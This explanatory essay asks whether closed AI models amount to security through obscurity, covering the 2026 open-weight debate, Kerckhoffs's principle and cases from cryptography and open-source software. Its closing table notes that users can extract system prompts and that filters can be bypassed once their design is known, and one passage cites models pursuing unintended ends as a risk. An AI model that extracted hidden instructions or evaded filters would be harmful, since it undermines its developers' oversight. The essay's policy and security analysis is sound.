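# Security through obscurity and open research in the AI safety debate

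## What is security through obscurity, and why is it invoked against closed AI models?

Security through obscurity means protecting a system mainly by keeping attackers from knowing how it works. Computer security specialists nearly always use the phrase as a criticism. Supporters of openness in AI apply it to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their most capable models but keep the models' workings secret. These critics argue that the secrecy protects very little, and that researchers around the world would make AI safer if they could examine the models than a handful of companies can by deciding in private. Their opponents reply that AI models differ from ordinary software in ways that matter to this argument, and that some models and findings are more useful to people who want to do harm than to people who want to prevent it.

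### What a developer can keep closed

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly short program and an enormous file of numbers called weights. In training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions, the weights, which nobody writes by hand, determine what the model does. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware and train it further, which changes how it behaves. The files vary greatly in size. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which runs on a laptop, has 30 billion parameters (here, another word for weights), according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Meta's larger Muse Spark has 816 billion, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark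 model for coding, agentic tasks*, and can run on two high-end desktop computers.

"Model internals" is a broader term that covers the weights, the intermediate computations the model performs on a particular input, and the code, data and methods the developer used to train it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers use a website, an app or an API (a channel for requests from other programs) to send text to the developer's or a partner's servers and get text back. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares this to renting a car whose engine the driver may not examine. The arrangement also lets the developer see the traffic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down.

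An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, agrees with nearly everyone else in the debate that the developer then cannot monitor how people use the model or take it back. People who download Muse Glimmer get the weights but not everything used to make them, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* pointed out. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models this way, but few of the well-known "open" models qualify. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", and Shivam is right to object, because the label suggests that outsiders have received what they would need to build the model, when they have received only the finished model.

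Releasing weights is also only one of three things people mean by openness in AI. A company can let chosen researchers study a closed model under set conditions, which is called structured access. It can also publish its findings, methods and code without releasing a model, which is called open research. Many developers do one of these without the others. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from people using evidence for one kind of openness to argue for another.

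### Kerckhoffs's principle, and two senses of obscurity

The distrust of secrecy comes from military ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, published an essay called *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. He listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second and most famous is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third confines the secret to a key that the correspondents can remember without written notes and change whenever they like. People now state Kerckhoffs's principle as the rule that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key.

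His reasons were practical. An army has to teach its cipher to many people, some of whom the enemy will capture or bribe, and it will also lose equipment. It can replace a key in minutes, but replacing the encryption method and retraining everyone who uses it might take years.

In a 1949 paper, Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, turned the rule into a working assumption that the enemy knows the system. In his notation, a secrecy system is a family of reversible transformations $T_k$, one for each key $k$. The sender picks a key and turns the message $M$ into a cryptogram $E = T_k(M)$. The enemy has $E$ and knows all the transformations and how likely each key is to be used, but doesn't know which key the sender picked. Security therefore depends entirely on the number of keys and on how little can be learned about them from $E$. A key of 128 binary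 digits has $2^{128}$ possible values, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, far too many to try them all. Shannon called the assumption pessimistic and hence safe, and thought it realistic in the long run too, since enemies tend to find out how systems work.

Neither man's rule requires publishing a design. A government that keeps its cipher secret still satisfies Kerckhoffs's rule if the cipher would remain secure after exposure. The case for publishing a design also assumes that outsiders who read it will find mistakes its makers missed. That is a claim about how people behave, and it could hold for some kinds of system but not others.

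"Obscurity" can mean relying on secrecy as the only protection or using it as one layer among several. Suppose a company lets its engineers log in to a server from home. Such logins normally go through port 22, a numbered entrance that attackers' scanning tools try first, so the company moves them to port 48,213. If it then stops asking for passwords because it assumes nobody will find the new port, an attacker can get in by spending a few minutes trying all 65,535 ports. If it still requires a cryptographic key, the same attacker can find the port but can't log in, and the company has fewer automated break-in attempts to deal with.

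Which sense applies depends on what would still stop an attacker if the secret got out. Kerckhoffs's principle rules out secrecy as the only protection but not as an extra layer, and people who run real systems disagree about how much such layers are worth. Closed AI developers hide their models' internals, but they also train the models to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor usage, and ban accounts. Most people who accuse them of security through obscurity don't specify which sense they mean, though they should.

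### The argument in use

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an early collective version of this argument in 2023, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It eventually drew 1,821 signatures, including those of the security expert Bruce Schneier, Yann LeCun (then at Meta) and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. The signatories conceded that people can abuse openly available models, but answered that the same is true of proprietary technology and asserted that experience shows "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

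In that last sentence, the signatories reject the strong position that closed control is the *only* path, but not weaker ones. They also asked for a broad spectrum of approaches, from open source to open science, and acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release models. Someone could sign the statement in good conscience while wanting more independent research and no release of dangerous weights.

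The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government not restrict open-weight models. Security Boulevard's *Why NTIA Support of Open-Source AI is Good for Security* (2024) then praised the agency for avoiding "security through obscurity", which it defined as protection that relies on hiding "sensitive information or capabilities". The word "capabilities" stretches the idea a good deal. Kerckhoffs was concerned with hiding how a lock works from someone who wants to pick it. Keeping a powerful tool away from someone who would misuse it is different, and it may or may not fail for the same reasons.

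The argument became central to American technology policy in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model not far behind the best American ones, and officials in Washington began discussing restrictions. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Palantir, responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, where he wrote that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026). Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

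Most of the letter is about access, competition and customers' control over their own technology. On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a released model is beyond its developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If society depends on a small number of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories also argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers use, so that they can detect and simulate attacks, and that open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more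 secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models.

One good example is enough to show that transparency "can be" safer, but it doesn't establish that transparency is safer for AI models. The precedent also involves source code, which programmers can read line by line and correct, while the request concerns weights, which nobody can read that way and which usually come without the data and methods used to produce them.

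### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He writes that he has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also thinks the ban under discussion, on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, would not stop the people he worries about, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

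His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. This has little to do with openness, and he notes that the most dangerous of these models might be trained in secret and given only to an army. His second worry is that people will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (they will pursue ends their makers did not intend). He says open-weight models "potentially" present a higher risk here, because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, nobody can easily monitor their use, and a developer cannot withdraw them.

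Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He acknowledges that open models might pass the tests, and points to research on training methods that might make them safer.

He accepts much of the letter but doesn't agree that open-weight models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The opposite seems to him at least as likely, and his main example is biology. But he added the word "necessarily", while the signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, so on a literal reading the two sides hardly contradict each other.

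The signatories and Amodei do disagree about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the question of harm answered before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is a sensible way to avoid needless rules if a company can correct a mistake after release. But the signatories themselves say that developers can't control weights once they are released, so the first demonstrated harm may come too late to act on. How bad that would be depends on what the model can do, and both sides can sound reasonable presumably because they have different models in mind.

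Anthropic has not always sounded so open to what testing might show. Three years earlier, according to Krikorian's *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Amodei told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". In November 2026 Guillaume Princen, who runs the company's international business, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. If the risk is higher by definition, no test could show otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request that nobody decide the matter in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also objects that praise for models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" is ambiguous when the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A testing rule that every strong open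 model fails would look a lot like a ban.

### Who gains from which answer

Almost everyone who has taken a prominent position in this debate also has a financial stake in it. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) explains that closed developers sell access to their models to recover the cost of building them. Wider adoption of open-weight models would raise sales of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's Huang says openly that "Free AI should be great for chips", as quoted in NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*. *The Great AI Rift* adds that Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals who charge.

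White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denies that this was ever his aim. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* expresses some doubt, noting that the remedies he prefers favour whoever already owns the computing power. The positions of OpenAI and Google are harder to classify because both signed the letter but keep their best models closed. A signature therefore shows opposition to restrictions, but not necessarily eagerness to publish weights.

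Meta built its reputation among developers with Llama, a series of open-weight models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise novel safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". ProductGeeks' *Meta is getting personal..again* interpreted this as a farewell to open models. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) considered a clean break from Llama. At launch, only selected partners could use it through an API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it more closed than the paid products of Meta's rivals, though Meta hoped to open later versions.

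Four months later, on 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2. An open-weight Muse Spark followed on 15 October, days after Meta announced its newest closed model, according to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*. The company now releases both open and closed models. The safety problems that Zuckerberg cited in 2025 were still unsolved when he changed course, and competition probably influenced each change at least as much as any view about security.

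Zuckerberg's case for openness in August was mostly about power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues for distributing superintelligence widely instead of centralising it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, likewise regards preventing concentrated power as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. They may well be right, but that argument would hold even if open models were somewhat less secure, and it can't show that they are more secure.

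### Three claims

The security argument itself runs together three claims that need different evidence.

1. Hiding internals gives little protection.
2. Outsiders with access find and fix flaws.
3. A worldwide community produces better safety methods than a few companies.

The claim that hiding a model's internals gives little protection descends from Kerckhoffs. It is stronger if attackers regularly defeat closed models without seeing inside them, or if they can steal or copy what the developer is hiding. It is weaker if having the weights lets people do damage that they could not do through the developer's service.

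Outside researchers can be given different degrees of access to a model, including structured access and publicly released weights, so even overwhelming proof that they find serious flaws would not settle whether the public needs the weights. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, replying to Princen's remark, told Cybernews that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model and that this allows people to fix them. However, someone still has to make the fix, and it has to reach the copies already in use.

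The claim about a worldwide community is a comparison, and it is the hardest of the three to test. It concerns where methods such as trained refusals, monitoring tools and techniques for inspecting a model come from, and whether they improve faster when many groups can build on one another's work. The companies behind the Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed three days after the letter to share security tools, are working on the assumption that they do. Open research could be enough to produce this faster improvement, even without open weights, and a company that keeps every model closed can still contribute by publishing its methods.

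## Did openness make cryptography and software more secure?

Engineers have decades of experience with open and secret designs for both ciphers and software. Open designs have been more secure on the whole, but by less than the slogan about obscurity suggests, and some of the exceptions are serious.

### Three ciphers

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card used to open office doors and pay bus fares. Its maker, NXP (formerly part of Philips), claimed that about 200 million MIFARE cards were in use, covering 85 per cent of the market. The card and reader each check that the other has the same key and then encrypt what they exchange, using a cipher called CRYPTO1, whose design NXP kept secret.

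The Mifare cipher stayed secret from the mid-1990s until 28 December 2007. On that day, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008), Karsten Nohl and two colleagues announced at a hacker conference that they had recovered it from images of the chip. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, showed how to automate most of the work of reconstructing a design from silicon alone, a task most people had thought too expensive.

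The cipher was weak because its keys had only 48 bits and the random numbers meant to make each session different were predictable. Nohl (2008) estimated that trying every key would take 50 minutes on $100,000 worth of specialised chips, and listed an algebraic attack that took 30 seconds on an ordinary PC. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the rest of the security mechanism and built two attacks on it. London's Oyster cards used the chip, and the Dutch government had been planning to put it in a national transport card.

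Nohl concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run, and that the lack of peer review hurts later. Here the short run lasted thirteen years, which is a long time for a commercial product, but by then NXP had sold a weak cipher worldwide and transport companies could not replace it quickly. Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* records that its researchers also wrote up countermeasures, though these could only limit particular attacks. *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015) reports that the Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless smartcard in the world in 2015.

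The Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, was developed in the opposite way. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited anyone to submit a cipher with a full public description. Fifteen entries qualified, and for about two years the entrants and other cryptographers tried to break them. Breaking a rival's cipher helped an entrant's own chances and made a good paper. Cryptographers found an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key still needs about $2^{126}$ steps, which is only about four times better than trying every key and far more than anyone can carry out.

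The contrast slightly overstates the benefits of openness. CRYPTO1 had to fit on a very cheap chip, and Nohl himself said that such limits make good cryptography very hard. A public cipher with a 48-bit key would also have been broken, and sooner. The contrast also suffers from selection bias, because secret ciphers that hold up don't produce conference papers. Governments still use unpublished algorithms for some of their traffic, and outsiders can't count how many have held up. Public review would very probably have revealed MIFARE's weaknesses to NXP and its customers before they had installed the system in several capital cities.

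The history of DES, the standard that AES replaced, shows that outsiders don't always know more than insiders. IBM designed DES in the early 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service. The government published the algorithm, but IBM and the NSA kept secret their reasons for choosing certain substitution tables in it, and many outsiders suspected a back door.

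In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and counts the differences between the results. If some differences are more common than chance would predict, they reveal information about the key. The technique was highly effective against several ciphers but surprisingly weak against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, explained in 1994 that his team had known the technique by 1974 and had built the cipher's tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, the team kept this secret because publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed a powerful method for attacking other ciphers.

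A small closed group knew about differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years before the open field did, and used that knowledge to make DES stronger. Keeping the attack secret did nothing for DES, which would have resisted it anyway, but it preserved the American lead in breaking other people's ciphers. The secrecy also harmed designers elsewhere. FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987, lacked adequate protection against the attack and was broken by it.

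Outsiders did find other weaknesses in DES. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford complained in the 1970s that its 56-bit key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which the tables resist much less well, so the designers had probably not anticipated it. In the 1970s most of the best code-breakers worked in secret, but by the time of the AES competition, a public contest could draw on a large academic field.

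### Many eyes, if they look

The corresponding belief about software is Linus's law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which the programmer Eric Raymond named after Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux. A bug that baffles one programmer may be obvious to another with a different background. If the second programmer can read the source code (the program as people write it), they can find the cause and propose a fix instead of just reporting a crash.

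People who quote the law tend to leave out a condition. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) cites Bruce Schneier's point that open source can increase security only if people study the code and its developers fix bugs promptly. The paper also reports a concern that those who benefit from open-source software have too little incentive to work on it.

Many flaws survive for years in public code. In 2010 Jon Corbet found that Linux kernel developers took about five years on average to notice security bugs (kees, 2016, *Security bug lifetime*). *The Scrutiny Gradient* (Bommarito, 2026), a draft survey of 22 basic Linux components, found a median of 4.7 years between a bug's introduction and its fix. Neither figure includes bugs that nobody has found yet.

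Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, is the best-known case. OpenSSL is a free library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011 a contributor added a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short text, stating its length, and asking for it back. The new code didn't verify the stated length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the letter plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

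Another member of the project had reviewed the change and missed the error. It stayed in released, public code for two years, until a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. The Google engineer was auditing the source line by line. Codenomicon used a testing tool that sends a program unusual inputs, a method that would also have worked on a closed product. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations, and many companies using it had evidently assumed that someone else was checking the code.

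The XZ backdoor was a different kind of near miss. XZ, a compression tool found on almost every Linux system, was maintained by one overworked volunteer. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected servers through their remote-login service. Jia Tan disguised the harmful code as test data. The script that activated it appeared only in the packaged download, not in the public repository where a reviewer would normally look.

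Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most servers run. Open development had let a stranger earn the right to release the software, and it also let Freund, who didn't work on XZ, find the cause of the delay. But no reviewer caught the backdoor, and it's worrying that its discovery depended on one person investigating slow logins.

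### Why the ideal case is a tie

Anecdotes like these can support either side. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, in general, openness helps attackers and defenders equally unless something specific favors one side.

Suppose a program has many bugs, and an hour of testing reveals bug $i$ at a small rate $\varepsilon_i$. After $t$ hours of testing, the chance that the bug is still there is $e^{-\varepsilon_i t}$. The program's remaining failure rate is the sum, over all bugs, of each bug's rate multiplied by its chance of having survived:

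$$E(t) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i e^{-\varepsilon_i t}$$

With only one kind of bug, this would fall very fast. Large programs, however, have a few easy bugs and a huge number of obscure ones. In a later version of the argument, Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, shows that after long testing the density of bugs with rate $\varepsilon$ is roughly $K/\varepsilon$, where $K$ depends on how good the code was to begin with. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

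$$E(t) \approx \int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \frac{K}{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon t}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{K}{t}$$

Ten times as much testing therefore cuts the failure rate to one tenth. This slow progress matches what engineers had observed since the 1980s, that software meant to run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least that many hours of testing.

Now suppose that withholding the source code makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. If the defenders tested with the source and only the attackers lack it, the attackers succeed at the rate $K/\lambda t$, and secrecy helps by a factor of $\lambda$. But if the defenders lacked the source too, their $t$ hours achieved only as much as $t/\lambda$ hours would have done with it. The attackers' rate is then

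$$\frac{K}{\lambda \cdot (t/\lambda)} = \frac{K}{t}$$

which is the same as for an open program. With $\lambda = 5$, for example, 10,000 hours of testing without the source remove only as many bugs as 2,000 hours with it. An attacker who also lacks the source needs five times as long to find one of the bugs that remain, so the two effects cancel.

A reader may object that software companies do test with the source. Anderson's reply is that a few dozen employees can't compete with tens of thousands of outside users, whose testing soon swamps the insiders' contribution. The tie rests on this step, so it's worth writing out. Call the insiders' hours $t_{in}$ and the outsiders' hours $t_{out}$. On Anderson's assumptions, attackers succeed at these rates:

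$$\text{closed: } \frac{K}{\lambda t_{in} + t_{out}} \qquad\qquad \text{open: } \frac{K}{t_{in} + t_{out}}$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and a hundred times as much outside testing as inside testing, the closed program does about 4 per cent better, which hardly matters. If the insiders do half the testing, attacks on the closed program succeed only a third as often. By this arithmetic, an open program does better only if openness attracts enough extra testing to make up the difference, or if its code was better to begin with.

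Anderson thinks people may write more carefully when they know that others will read their code, and users of open software may report faults more readily. He notes that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users and so should have been ten to twenty times more reliable. Something evidently helped Linux close the gap. The comparison is rough, since reported vulnerabilities aren't equally serious and don't measure reliability directly, but it is plausible that Linux did better than its number of users would predict.

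The tie between open and closed systems also requires that the bugs be numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately. Developers often take longer, and Anderson cites an old study of IBM's mainframe software in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them.

Even if openness helps attackers and defenders equally, one side may start with an advantage. A year earlier, Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* had described a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker, Paddy, can spare 1,000 hours a year. A defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours a year. With a million bugs to find, testing turns up one every thousand hours on average, so Paddy finds one in his first year and Brian finds 10,000. (Anderson's text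 gives 100,000, ten times what his starting figures imply.) Brian has found only 1 per cent of the bugs, so there is a 99 per cent chance that he has missed the one Paddy found.

Brian's ten-thousandfold advantage in effort helps him little, because he must find nearly every bug, while Paddy needs only one. Anderson saw a few ways around this problem, such as removing a whole class of bugs with one repair or making the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. A cipher is about as small as such a part can get, which is probably one reason public review worked so well for AES.

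### Do the bugs ever run out?

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded from this kind of reasoning that finding and publishing flaws might do more harm than good. If the supply of bugs is practically endless, fixing one barely improves the program, while announcing it exposes everyone who hasn't installed the fix. He studied four operating systems and found no convincing decline in the rate of newly reported flaws in three of them: Windows NT, Solaris and FreeBSD.

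Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested this on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers prioritize security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities discovered between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each had been introduced. Eighty-seven of them, or 62 per cent, had been there from the start of the study. This is roughly proportional to the amount of old code, since 61 per cent of the code in the final version had also been there from the start.

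Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models on the data, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42 over the period, which implied that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws. The model's formula for the rate is Anderson's $K/t$ with a constant added to the elapsed time $t$.

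The supply of bugs in OpenBSD was therefore not endless, and Ozment and Schechter concluded that its security improved with age, though slowly. Half of the old flaws that came to light took at least 2.6 years to do so. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline in discoveries might reflect waning interest, and that they had no closed system for comparison. FreeBSD was just as open as OpenBSD, and Rescorla found no clear decline there, although his data on the age of flaws were less reliable. If the difference is real, OpenBSD's unusually determined developers deserve at least some of the credit that people give to openness.

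### When disclosure helps

Armies have a slogan of their own, "loose lips sink ships", and presumably know their business as well as cryptographers do. Peter Swire, then a law professor at Ohio State University, set the two slogans side by side in an article of 2004 and concluded that both are often wrong. He considers how far a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and how far it helps defenders, by teaching them to fix it or by warning more of them. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four combinations, which look like this with examples added:

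| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: facts that anyone can look up | Open source: a cipher published for review |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the route of a troopship | Information sharing: a warning passed between the FBI and the CIA |

Openness is clearly right only in the top right box. In the bottom right box, it is sensible to tell only the defenders, if possible.

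How much attackers learn from a disclosure depends on what they could have found out for themselves. A hidden trap works well against the first soldier to walk down a path, but badly against an attacker who can try a thousand times without loss and learn from each attempt, as attackers in computing usually can. Swire's abstract, circulated in Farber's (2004) *Interesting article on security and disclosure*, names firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms as things that hackers can attack repeatedly. A MIFARE card is a good example, since anyone could buy one and take it apart at leisure. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* points to the opposite case of secret surveillance, where staying hidden helps the eavesdropper a great deal.

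Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many independent users, no way to tell only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them to act. A general can tell his officers about a weakness and order them to fix it, but nobody can do that with the millions of strangers who run a popular program, so a public announcement may be the only way to reach them.

*Security by Obscurity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, replied that this slightly misses the point of the cryptographers' rule. Cryptographers keep secrets too, but they choose them carefully. A mathematician can calculate how long a key would take to guess, but nobody can say how long an enemy would take to guess a design. The navy relies on hiding the ship's route because it can't encrypt a ship. This seems right, and it fits Swire's argument better than the reply implies, because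 keeping a design secret is a poor choice when there is a better defence, but sometimes there isn't one.

For about twenty years, obscurity apparently protected the processors that guard the PINs of cash cards, mostly because nobody was curious about them. Anderson describes how hardly anyone outside the banking industry had examined them before researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more attacks, the technology became largely ineffective, and the banks had no second line of defence.

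### From full disclosure to bounties

Once an outsider finds a flaw, somebody has to decide whom to tell. Johnson (2017), in *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity*, traces full disclosure, or telling everyone everything at once, to a dispute about locks and safes in about 1853. Some people feared that publishing the weaknesses of locks would train burglars, while others answered that burglars already knew about them.

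Computer security researchers had the same argument in the 1990s. Many had privately reported flaws to software companies that did nothing, so they began posting full details to mailing lists such as Bugtraq. The posts got the companies' attention, but they also gave attackers working instructions before anyone had a fix.

Some companies went to court to keep security flaws from being published. In 2003 Citibank obtained an order against reporting cash-machine flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers had rushed to publish their findings just before the hearing, and the report was downloaded more than 110,000 times. In 2008 NXP asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud's paper on MIFARE. The judge refused, holding that any damage would result from the sale of a defective chip rather than from the paper.

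Most researchers and companies have since settled on coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker about a flaw privately, gives it a deadline to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Hall and colleagues describe both steps as best practice because the private report allows repairs before attackers hear of the flaw, and publication informs everyone affected. Anderson thought that without the threat of publication "little may get done". Even a deadline doesn't guarantee action, and one company spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, has given makers 90 days as its standard since 2014.

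Companies also began to pay for bug reports. Netscape did so for its browser in 1995, and such bug bounties are now routine at large technology firms. Bounties are a practical way to meet Schneier's condition, because they pay for the attention that Linus's law depends on. They also work for products whose source code is not published.

None of this helps much if the fix doesn't reach the people who need it. Anderson observed in the early 2000s that most network attacks used flaws for which a fix already existed. Users may not even hear about a fix. Bommarito counted 23,122 security-related changes in his 22 Linux components and found that only 5.6 per cent had a CVE number, the public identifier that administrators use to track flaws. An attacker who reads the changes can spot a repaired flaw that many users have never heard of. Schneier writes on his blog, Schneier on Security, that AI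 systems are getting really good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that both attackers and defenders will use them. If finding flaws becomes easy for everyone, the time it takes to repair them and install the fixes will matter more than it did when Anderson left it out of his analysis.

Openness has improved security when capable people had a reason to examine a system, its makers could and did fix the flaws they found, and the fixes reached users before attackers could do much with the findings. It does the least harm when attackers could have easily learned the secret anyway. The AES competition met these conditions almost fully, because the review came before anybody depended on the cipher and NIST could drop a broken candidate without harm. MIFARE's reviewers were just as capable, but they examined the cards when millions were already in use.

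## Is a closed AI model a case of security through obscurity?

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) makes the strongest form of the accusation. It argues that good security allows no black boxes, and that AI built on large language models violates Kerckhoffs's principle unless the organisation using it built it in-house and fully understands it. But Kerckhoffs's requirement was that a system stay secure after the enemy has learned how it works. A model can fail that test even if the company that built it understands it perfectly. Phone encryption passes, although most phone owners have no idea how it works.

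People who make this accusation also overlook that developers of closed models keep several things secret, not just one, and that leaking some of them can matter far more than leaking others.

### The test, item by item

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, gives a practical version of Kerckhoffs's rule. Testers should assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. The defence may still rely on a secret value, but the developer must be able to replace it easily, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each query meet both conditions, but a fixed secret number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

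Applied to the main things a closed developer hides, the test gives mixed results:

| | What the developer hides | Does safety depend on the secret? | Can the developer replace it after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | The finished model, including its trained refusals | Yes, if the model can help someone do serious harm | No, the stolen copy keeps working |
| **Training method** | Data, code and techniques | Mostly not; the value is largely commercial | No, but a thief still has to pay for the training |
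| **System prompt** | Standing instructions added to each conversation | It shouldn't | Yes, in minutes, but users can extract the new one too |
| **Filter design** | What the filters look for, and how | Yes, if knowing the design is enough to get past it | Usually, but the new filter may share the old one's weakness |

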